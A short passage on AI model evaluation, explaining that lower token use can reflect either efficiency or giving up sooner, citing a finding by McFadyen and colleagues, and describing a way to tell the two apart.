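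A model that uses fewer tokens may be working more efficiently or giving up sooner, and the token count alone doesn't show which. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more efficient on four of six tests, needing fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. A customer could check which explanation applies by giving the old and new models the same hard tasks, forcing both to continue after their first answer, and comparing how much each improves.
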